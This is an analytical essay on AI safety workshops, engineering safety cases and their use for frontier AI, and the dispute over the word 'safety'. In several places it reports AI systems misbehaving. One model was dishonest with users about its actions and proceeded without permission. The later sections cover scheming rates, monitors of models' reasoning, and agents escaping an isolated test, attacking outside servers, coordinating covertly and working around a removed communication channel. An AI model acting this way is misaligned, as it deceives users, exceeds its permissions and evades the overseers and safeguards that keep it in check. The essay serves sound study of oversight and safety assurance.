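The workshops strengthened the organisers' contacts more than they advanced joint research. Mallah, whom nobody questioned in Pittsburgh in 2016, was still organising AISafety with McDermid and Castillo-Effen seven years later. Pedroza, Chen and colleagues summarise a meeting in Vienna in *The IJCAI-ECAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022). Their summary of the next one, *The IJCAI-23 Joint Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), covers a merger with another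 series, in Macau that August. Its 14 authors include Bettina Könighofer, who had helped to develop shielding. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not co-write either summary.

Safety engineers also took up terms from AI research. The committee behind ISO/IEC TR 5469 discussed reward hacking in 2024, six years after the term appeared in WAISE's call, but it could equally have got the term from *Concrete Problems*. The two fields also met outside these workshops. In 2022, Russell and Sanjit Seshia, a specialist in formal verification, both spoke at a workshop on provably safe AI, listed in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*. Seshia's subject was what can be stated and proved about agents in the real world, much the same question that Muehlhauser had put to Vassev and Schumann almost a decade before.

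WAISE was still meeting alongside SAFECOMP in 2024. It is unclear whether SafeAI and AISafety are still running in 2026. IJCAI's 2026 programme included a new workshop for people who work on robots, autonomous vehicles, medical devices and weapons. Its call for papers, *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI*, covers verification and safe reinforcement learning, so the workshop is closer to the vehicle workshops of 2017 than to the mixed workshops of 2019.

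People who study the field from outside have taken over the work of mapping it. On 1 and 2 October 2026, philosophers in Copenhagen hosted a meeting to characterise and criticise research on AI safety and existential risk. Its first question, according to PhilEvents' *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop*, was what the landscape of these research communities looks like and what tensions exist within it.

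## Safety cases, from nuclear plants to frontier AI models

The workshops never produced the shared vocabulary their organisers wanted, but AI companies have since taken up one of the safety engineers' best-known methods, the safety case. The organisation that builds or runs a system normally writes the case, in which it argues to someone who can refuse permission that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Since 2024 several developers of frontier models have promised safety cases, and safety engineers dispute whether the results qualify as safety cases.

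### Reactors and oil platforms

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York assessment of AI safety cases. Safety cases reached the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the platform started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Leaking gas exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

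Inspectors used to check offshore platforms against detailed rules, which an operator could satisfy without thinking about how a missing valve, a maintenance permit and a change of shift might combine to cause an accident. With a safety case, the operator has to identify the hazards itself and convince the regulator that they are under control. The law sets the goal but not the method, so a new kind of platform doesn't need a new rulebook. Health care and high-rise housing have since adopted safety cases, and the standard UL 4600 requires one for a self-driving car.

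### A safety case for a bread slicer

A safety case has a top claim, the context in which the claim holds, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for the smallest claims. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also has a symbol for the reasoning that connects one claim to the next. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

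One example is a bread slicer with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A switch stops the blade when the cover rises 5 mm. The test results below are invented.

- Claim 1: The slicer is acceptably safe for bakery staff to use and clean.
- Context: Trained adults use it indoors, on mains power, for up to ten years.
- Reasoning: The hazard analysis found two hazards, the moving blade and live wiring, so the claim holds if the maker has controlled both.
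- Claim 1.1: Nobody can touch the blade while it is moving.
  - Claim 1.1.1: The blade stops within one second of the cover rising 5 mm. Evidence: 500 timed stops, the slowest taking 0.8 seconds.
  - Claim 1.1.2: Nobody can reach the blade in less than one second. Evidence: film of 20 bakers opening the cover and reaching in, the fastest taking 1.3 seconds.
  - Claim 1.1.3: The switch and the brake work when needed. Evidence: failure data for both parts.
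- Claim 1.2: Nobody can touch live wiring. Evidence: inspection and electrical tests.

The 500 timed stops are evidence about fingers only because claim 1.1.2 connects the two. If the stopping times appeared directly under claim 1.1, an assessor would ask how they supported that claim.

A good safety case also records any doubt that, if correct, would break part of its argument. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, and the author has to answer it or state that it remains unresolved.

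| Doubt | Claim it threatens | What the maker does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes may be slower than new ones | 1.1.1 | Wears out a set of brakes artificially and repeats the test. The slowest stop takes 0.95 seconds |
| The bakers in the film were not in a hurry | 1.1.2 | Films them again at the end of a busy shift. The fastest takes 0.9 seconds, so the claim is false, and the maker fits a faster brake |
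| Staff may tape down the switch | 1.1.3 | Fits a switch that is harder to defeat, and asks the bakery's owner to accept the risk that remains |

Here the second doubt led the maker to improve the slicer. The change was cheap only because the maker was still designing the machine. This is why safety engineers begin the safety case at the start of a project and update it until the system goes out of use.

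### Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked with the Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. Those who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork, and BAE Systems left more than 40% of the listed hazards open.

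Engineers call this "paper safety". Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage it through confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that engineers dealt with this criticism long ago by adding defeaters. That seems too optimistic, because a defeater helps only if somebody with the power to stop the project insists on an answer. The Nimrod team recorded its doubts in a list of open hazards, and the project went ahead anyway.

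Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", so that its writers would start by looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases. They therefore criticise a suggestion in AI research that assessors should review a risk case alongside the safety case, pointing out that its inventors meant it as a replacement. This corrects the history but doesn't show that a second document would be useless, since having somebody argue the opposite side is a reasonable protection against confirmation bias.

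### How AI researchers took up the method

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) was one of two papers that introduced safety cases to frontier AI. It sorts the possible safety arguments into four types: inability to cause a catastrophe, sufficiently strong control measures, trustworthiness, and deference to credible AI advisers. It also rates sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three.

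Buhl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and they offer safety cases as one way to do it. They consider a system safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, which is nearly the definition of safety in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research programme in 2024 and has published outline arguments for others to fill in. Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote the method into their safety frameworks, the policies that describe what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) adopted AISI's definition of a safety case, taken almost word for word from British defence practice. Anthropic said its sketches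 were only argument structures and a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

In 2025 the York safety engineer Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, including John McDermid, published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the technical and social parts of the argument, and a grounded one follows established practice, including attention to context and the size of each risk. The paper covers both narrow systems and general-purpose models, and treats the new hazards of frontier models as part of one larger case rather than separately.

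The other response was the 2026 assessment, which Habli also co-wrote. Feakins and colleagues observe that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if the researchers drop the practices that produced the record. The main practice Feakins and colleagues find missing is safety work throughout a system's life. AI safety cases have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because tests didn't find it doing anything dangerous. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made during design, and that firing birds at it is only one step in a longer argument.

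They illustrate the alternative with a GSN diagram whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events under that claim are deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the diagram gives controls during development, at release and afterwards. In a basic version for weapons, the training data contain dangerous knowledge, which a developer can't entirely remove. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many requests, further training in reasoning about safety rules catches some of the rest, and a named person accepts the remaining risk.

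This is better than a list of test results, but the evidence in the diagram comes from published research on various models, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The top claim is also stronger than a safety engineer would normally make. Its wording is "does not lead", whereas the wording for an aircraft would be "acceptably safe".

### A claim that a model can't do something

The simplest AI safety case is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model that can't help with an attack needs no safeguard against that use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a January 2026 survey, lists capability-based claims like this one as one of three broad kinds, along with direct assertions of safety and claims that hold only under stated constraints.

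AISI's researchers published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks in 2024. One of its claims is that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A developer using the template would support its overall argument as follows:

1. List the ways the model could add to the danger, for example by letting an unskilled person carry out an attack that used to need an expert.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each of them, since nobody wants to test the model on a real bank.
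3. Decide the conditions of the test, including the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the help it gets from people.
4. Report the results, and argue from them that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

The context is the planned release, meaning who will be able to use the model, through what software, and with what tools. If the developer later connects the model to a program that scans networks, the context changes and the developer needs to reopen the argument.

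Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim because the template places evidence beneath it without any reasoning to connect the two. Putting stopping times under a claim about fingers is the same mistake. The safety case needs an argument that the test tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can, and that criminals won't do better with more time.

A model that fails a task in every test may still be able to do it. If it fails all 50 attempts, its success rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. But a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 about 61% of the time, and an attacker who let it try 500 times would get at least one success with 99% probability. Fifty failures are therefore little reassurance where an attacker can easily retry without being noticed.

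The phrase "no risk" is also a problem, because Guide 51 and HSE both treat zero risk as impossible to promise. A claim that the model adds no more than a stated amount to the existing risk would be weaker, but a reader could check it.

Inability claims also suit only weak models, which fall far short of being able to do harm, so a developer has to replace them as its models improve. The replacement has to come from the other types of argument Clymer and colleagues describe, all of which are meant to show why a model that could do harm won't.

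### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In late September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. It also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been dishonest with users about its actions and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

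Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure. The documents cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains it and how it monitors it. Then:

- Somebody outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
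- Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The company's internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.
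- After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

This partly answers York's main criticism, since the argument now begins before training ends and a new discovery can reopen it. In the dissent report, someone sets out defeaters that must be answered, and the veto lets somebody insist on an answer, which nobody could do in the Nimrod case. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

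The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that fully implementing OpenAI's guidelines would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. But he doubted that all the items together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he was uneasy about relying on a list. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. His doubt about the list is well founded, because the safety case for a slicer is the argument that its switch, its brake and a manager's signature are enough, and OpenAI's guidelines mostly just list safeguards.

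A claim-by-claim argument appeared in November, when OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models from inside the company, partly to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
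- The models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
- If a model did reason its way to subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. A model that hid its intentions well could pass every test and leave a clean record, so finding no problems is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have shown some. An assessor with limited time should probably start with the fourth claim.

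Apollo will have six people in OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A nuclear inspector does not need the operator's agreement to enter the plant or report what a worker said.

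### Four objections from a safety engineer's side

Khlaaf and Myers West objected in April 2025 that AI companies had changed the meaning of "safety case". The companies have since revised some of the practices that Khlaaf and Myers West described.

A safety case, they write, shows that a system meets a threshold, so it can't also set that threshold. In engineering, the tolerable risk is set first, outside the safety case. Google DeepMind's framework, however, had referred to using a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. In September 2025 DeepMind described its safety case reviews as detailed analyses showing that it had reduced risks to manageable levels. That returns the safety case to its usual role, but no one can test a threshold as vague as "manageable".

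Lawmakers have started to specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, although the company says its safeguards also address lesser harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, extends its risk procedures to catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. Neither the Act nor OpenAI's definition gives a tolerable probability, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers set their own criteria for accepting a risk. The objection therefore still holds for probability, the half of risk that Chauncey Starr most wanted society to decide.

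Khlaaf and Myers West also insist that a safety case needs a defined use, because nobody can assess an AI system's safety in the abstract. Buhl and colleagues require a case to state how the model will be deployed, such as through the company's own servers or by free release. That specifies who can access the model but not how they will use it. The objection is weaker against a safety case for a training run, which uses known computers and staff for a known purpose. In this way a training run is more like a chemical plant than a consumer product is, and OpenAI's shift from release to training makes the method easier to apply.

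They are right on a third point, that a safety case is an argument and not a mitigation, since a document doesn't prevent harm by itself. DeepMind's framework had listed safety cases among its mitigations, which could lead a company to count the paperwork as an extra layer of protection. OpenAI's guidelines avoid this by treating the safeguards as the subject of the case. The veto is a real control, but its value depends on whether anyone ever uses it.

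Khlaaf and Myers West's last objection concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. DeepMind had proposed safety cases that red-teaming would validate. They argue that a case should rest on established kinds of hazard analysis, such as failure mode and effects analysis, or fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Red-teaming finds some of the ways a model can fail, whereas a hazard analysis is an attempt to list them all and trace their causes.

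OpenAI's guidelines still rely on tests, reviews and attacks on its own defences. The item closest to a hazard analysis is a check that the list of remaining risks is complete, which is what prompted Mowshowitz's worry about lists. Feakins and colleagues share much of the objection, but they think AI developers' "threat models", which describe how a model could lead to disaster, are equivalent to the hazardous events of Guide 51. If so, developers have already begun a hazard analysis and need to extend it to causes and controls.

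### Replies and open disputes

The York engineers are more hopeful than Khlaaf and Myers West about extending the method to new harms. Fearnley and Habli suggest that as "safety" comes to cover more, whoever writes a safety case has to state which harms it covers, why they matter, how far the developer has reduced them, and for whom. A developer who writes "this argument concerns help with biological weapons and does not address users' mental health" is clearer than one who writes "this model is safe". The benefit depends on readers demanding these details, since a company can otherwise call a document a "safety case" without providing them.

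Safety cases also have critics on the AI side. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the danger of AI systems subverting their developers, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both describe the same good practice, but Greenblatt worries about what happens to it in a company that wants to release a product. The Nimrod shows that this worry applies to engineers too.

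Organisations are a weak point in any safety case. Feakins and colleagues disagree with AISI researchers' suggestion that arguments about a developer's culture matter mainly for less capable systems. They think a more capable and less transparent system depends even more on the people around it. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, gave this view some support when he left and wrote that the company was not taking the care he thought necessary. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he wants AI companies to have the layers of redundancy found at nuclear plants and busy airports. This is one person's account, but few people were better placed to judge the reports that safety cases draw on for evidence.

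How a safety case should treat extinction is also unsettled. Feakins and colleagues note that if a harm is infinitely severe, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because it lets a developer stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it any less likely, and no finite cost could be disproportionate. ALARP would then forbid the system. A developer can avoid this only by giving extinction a finite weight, and that choice belongs to society, as does the choice of how many road deaths to tolerate.

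### Could anyone support a claim of one in 100,000?

Khlaaf and Myers West use safety integrity levels as an example of a proper threshold. The strictest figure in these levels is SIL 4's one failure in 100,000 uses. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the levels AI companies use to grade dangerous capabilities may be an equivalent, but none of those includes a failure rate.

Testing alone could support a failure rate below one in 100,000 for a single, repeatable task. For 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, a hundred times as many as for the network in the warehouse truck. Developers can feasibly run that many tests on software, but not drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to test a self-driving car. But at a failure rate of one in 100,000, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. If a single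 failure could be catastrophic, the claim has to cover a whole year of use, and nobody can observe enough years to test it.

The figure must therefore come from an argument, and the argument might be wrong. Suppose the case concludes that the yearly risk is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its reasoning is unsound, for instance because the model recognised the tests, and if it is unsound the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

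0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, ten times the target. Almost all of it comes from the doubt about the argument, so making the calculated risk even smaller would achieve nothing. To get below 1 in 100,000, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the reasoning.

A second argument based on different evidence would help a great deal. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being unsound, both would be unsound only once in 10,000 cases, and they would contribute only one in a million to the risk. But the arguments for a frontier model tend to share a weakness. If a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching, the capability tests, the alignment tests and the record of internal use could all be misleading, just as a flood can stop both a cooling pump and its backup. Robinson raises this possibility about the latest models.

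Current measurements are a long way from such figures. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced the rate of scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's wishes, from over 10% to under 1%. If that is a tenfold reduction, it matches the bottom of SIL 1. The top of SIL 4 would require a reduction 10,000 times larger. The measured rates also come from tests designed to provoke scheming, so nobody knows how they relate to rates in ordinary use.

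A claim of one in 100,000 is more plausible where conventional equipment limits the damage. If a language model sets the slice thickness on a slicing machine and a separate switch stops the blade, the claim can be based on the reliability of the switch. But that safety case covers only the one machine, not the general model inside it.

For the general model, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. An honest bound might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If a company published its bound and the argument behind it, regulators and the public would have a specific risk they could refuse to accept.

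## The charge that AI companies took over the word "safety"

Until companies publish such bounds, they decide privately how much risk from their models is tolerable. Some safety engineers see this as part of a larger problem. They accuse AI companies and researchers who worry about extinction of taking over the word "safety" and dropping the requirements that made the word useful.

The most prominent of these critics is Heidy Khlaaf, who specialises in critical systems such as nuclear plants and power grids and was once a safety engineer at OpenAI. She is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In 2023 she wrote a paper for the security company Trail of Bits on assessing the risks of AI-based systems. The fullest version of the charge is in her 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, where they call the companies' takeover of the word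 "safety revisionism".

### The engineers' complaint

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have merged safety with alignment. To an engineer, a system that harms its surroundings is unsafe even when the harm comes from the purpose somebody gave it. A crop-spraying drone that follows a farmer's instructions exactly but lets pesticide drift over a school is aligned with the farmer, yet still unsafe for the children. This criticism applies more to the companies than to MIRI, because Soares distinguished safety engineering from alignment theory in 2015.

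They make a similar point about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack. They regard these as tests for misuse, a problem governments have dealt with before in nuclear proliferation and computer crime. Such tests reveal little about the hazards of a particular installation, since a model that knows nothing about explosives can still misread a pressure gauge in a chemical plant.

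Khlaaf and Myers West support their complaint that developers seldom name a use for their models by comparing AI with aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. They therefore reject scores on general puzzles as evidence that a model is fit to select military targets. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who criticise the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, likewise argue that nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined scope.

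This is a strong argument against calling a general-purpose model "safe" without qualification. However, engineers sometimes assess a component before they know where it will be used. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part without a particular car in mind if it writes down its assumptions about how carmakers will use the part. Each carmaker must then check those assumptions. An AI developer could do the same, although the assumptions for a chatbot that will discuss anything would be very hard to check.

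The most serious accusation is that companies have taken a decision about risk that belongs to the public. Chauncey Starr thought technologists should only measure risks and, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, saw experts who make the decisions themselves as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies justify making the decision themselves by citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence, and use both to put AI into weapons and infrastructure faster and under weaker limits. They also reject average human performance as the limit for military AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

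Khlaaf and Myers West's main evidence concerns the US Department of Defense, which set up Task Force Lima to develop a way of evaluating general-purpose models for military use. They say the task force evaluated capabilities instead of building on established safety practice, and that it ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

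Khlaaf and Myers West say the new meaning has also done political harm. Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". They reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. They think Vance could treat safety as the opposite of building because talk of alignment had separated the word from its origins in engineering.

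In 2026 Khlaaf repeated the charge in an interview for Computer Says Maybe's *The AI Safety Circus*. According to the podcast's summary, the industry is trying to "redefine and shrink" her field and advertises benchmark scores that are meaningless at best. That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems could endanger humanity. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites analysts who thought the companies wanted public favour and influence over the rules before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who had led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk pushed aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems that kill people.

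The companies' motives are a good reason to want independent evidence, but they don't make the warning false. The Singularity Institute was already campaigning about the danger in 2004, eleven years before OpenAI was founded.

### More harms and weaker requirements

Khlaaf thinks the industry has shrunk the engineers' field, whereas Fearnley and Habli describe how the word "safety" has widened. They use the idea of concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe how words for harm gradually come to cover more things. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" referred to children's aggression that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. The term then spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or threatening somebody online, and vertically to milder behaviour, including acts that were unintentional or happened only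 once.

Fearnley and Habli classify existential risk from AI as horizontal creep, because it introduces a new kind of concern, and harm to users' emotional wellbeing as vertical creep.

Khlaaf's description and theirs can both be right, since people can apply a word to more harms while asking for less evidence before they use it. A company might publish a long report on weapons, deception and users' moods without stating a tolerable rate of harm for any of them. The report would look thorough because it covered so many topics, but an engineer would have no stated rate to check the system against.

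Fearnley and Habli see benefits in widening the meaning of "safety". A nuclear plant was largely a closed system whose failures engineers understood well, but an AI model can affect millions of people in ways that no earlier machine could. A broader meaning encourages developers to look for those effects and the ways they combine.

The confusion leads to quarrels over whose methods count, which matter because a field's boundaries influence who gets funding and whom governments consult. The word may also lose its meaning. After Britain's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", or passing off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. For example, a model that learns more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous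 answers about drugs, and its developer could credit this to safety research. Fearnley and Habli sensibly advise everyone to say explicitly what they mean by safety, but a company that benefits from the confusion has little reason to do so.

### How people worried about extinction see the word

Some of the people accused of borrowing the word agree that they did so on purpose. In 2026, a long-standing member of the community that worries about extinction from AI wrote that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern respectable, by putting it alongside uncontroversial aims such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing, and gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. This is one participant's interpretation, and the phrase predates 2015, since Yampolskiy proposed AI safety engineering in 2011.

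On this account, the plan worked so well that the community lost track of its own subject. Some members began to say "AI existential safety" when they meant safety from extinction, while others used "alignment" for the problem of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The meanings of these terms drifted too, and some researchers now call their work "alignment" to distance themselves from people who worry about extinction.

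This supports part of the engineers' charge, because the borrowing was deliberate. But researchers did it to connect the two subjects, before the companies' safety frameworks existed. The same writer also complains that the broad label has made it easier for politicians and technology companies to dismiss every concern at once. Khlaaf and Myers West made much the same complaint about Vance, but each side blames the other for giving the word a bad name.

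Others who fear extinction would gladly give up the word "safety". One of them objects that it sounds like a refusal to take any risk, and that a useless machine could count as safe. The writer adds that ordinary engineering does not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, which is also the principle behind ALARP. But the writer's own definition of a "safe" general AI would surprise an engineer, since it only requires that releasing the AI carry no more than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

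If such a system had exactly that chance of killing one billion of the world's eight billion people, each person's risk of death would be

0.5 × 1/8 ≈ 6%

which is more than 600 times the upper limit that Starr recommended for a whole year. The writer doesn't claim that this is acceptable. The figure is a minimum for a field that the writer expects to do worse, and it comes with a guess that anybody who got below 50% could easily go much lower. The comparison is with a computer program that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If its errors are independent, somebody can run it about 6,800 times, take the majority answer and be right 95% of the time.

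Nobody can release a superintelligence 6,800 times, so the comparison works only if whoever understands enough to pass 50% also understands enough to solve the rest. That might be true, but engineers have generally found the opposite, since each higher safety integrity level takes more work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose an inclusive definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They criticise both the habit of reserving the term for catastrophes caused by future systems and the increasingly popular view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that many researchers would accept the inclusive definition if asked but use a narrower one when deciding whose work counts. They want people to judge each project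 on its merits, and governments to consult those who study present harms as well as those who study catastrophes.

This is a good answer to the question of who belongs, but it doesn't address Khlaaf's complaint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field of research, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a condition of a system. A company can do a lot of AI safety research in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense and still sell a product that is unsafe in the engineers' sense. Much of the confusion comes from treating the research as evidence that the product is safe.

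### Is extinction outside the engineers' sense?

Guide 51's definition of harm has no upper limit, so it would include a disaster that killed everybody, although Fearnley and Habli put existential risk in a new category. Haslam's vertical creep extends a concept only to milder cases, so applying "safety" to a more severe form of the same harm would not be creep. Starr's societal risk was already meant for single events that kill many people.

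A better reason for the new category is that existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but lose control of their own affairs. The table separates the cases.

| Event | Harm under Guide 51? | Existential risk? | Is there a record to estimate its probability from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital program miscalculates a drug dose | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI system kills everybody | Yes | Yes | No |
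| AI systems take over all governments and injure nobody | No | Yes | No |

The dispute over the second event is about probability, and here Khlaaf's position is stronger. In September 2026 the AI Now Institute quoted her as saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Two months later, according to the institute's press coverage page *Too Big to Fire?* (2026), she again separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the established methods of risk assessment.

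Nobody can test a forecast of extinction, or the failure rate of the SIL 3 blade switch, by waiting for the result. Engineers accept the switch's failure rate because they can break the accident into steps and gather evidence about each. It is reasonable to ask the same of a claim about extinction. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to act outside the limits its developers set, get around their safeguards, prevent people from stopping it, and be able to kill on an enormous scale. Evidence can count for or against each of these steps.

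### The agents that left their tests

Evidence about the first two steps emerged in 2026. In July, OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, which are models that can plan and use software tools by themselves, when the agents broke out of an environment that should have been isolated and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research got limited access to OpenAI's records for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had not meant them to communicate, and that 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests, apparently on a smaller scale.

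Some of OpenAI's agents seem to have recognised that they were exceeding the test's scope and carried on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. In its public account, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

Khlaaf says in AI Now Institute's *what really happened when openai bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She also thinks attributing autonomy or intent to the models is convenient for the company, because it excuses the people in charge and advertises the product. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, likewise describes "a chain of poor human decisions".

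The record supports the critics on OpenAI's responsibility. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that monitors of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but were not running during the tests. There had also been a warning on 4 July, when the agents caused an outage inside OpenAI after gaining privileges they should not have had. The company corrected the fault and continued training. Similar patterns appear in other accidents Leveson has studied and in the report on the Nimrod.

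Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told CBS News that the incident was "clear evidence" that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely.

Khlaaf and Hobbhahn disagree less than they appear to. Khlaaf's claim that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well short of Hugging Face's data is about the safeguard. An agent that acts outside its permission is still a hazard even if a good security system would contain it, just as a moving blade is still a hazard under a good guard. That hazard is no longer speculative, and an engineer can record it without deciding whether the agents intended anything, as Leveson and Thomas recommend.

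The agents also adapted to a safeguard, which a blade cannot do. OpenAI removed the platform they had been using to communicate, and within days they had found another way. This is the best evidence so far for the fear that the hazard will react to the safeguards, but it is limited, because the monitors were off and nobody knows how the agents would have fared against all the safeguards OpenAI could have used.

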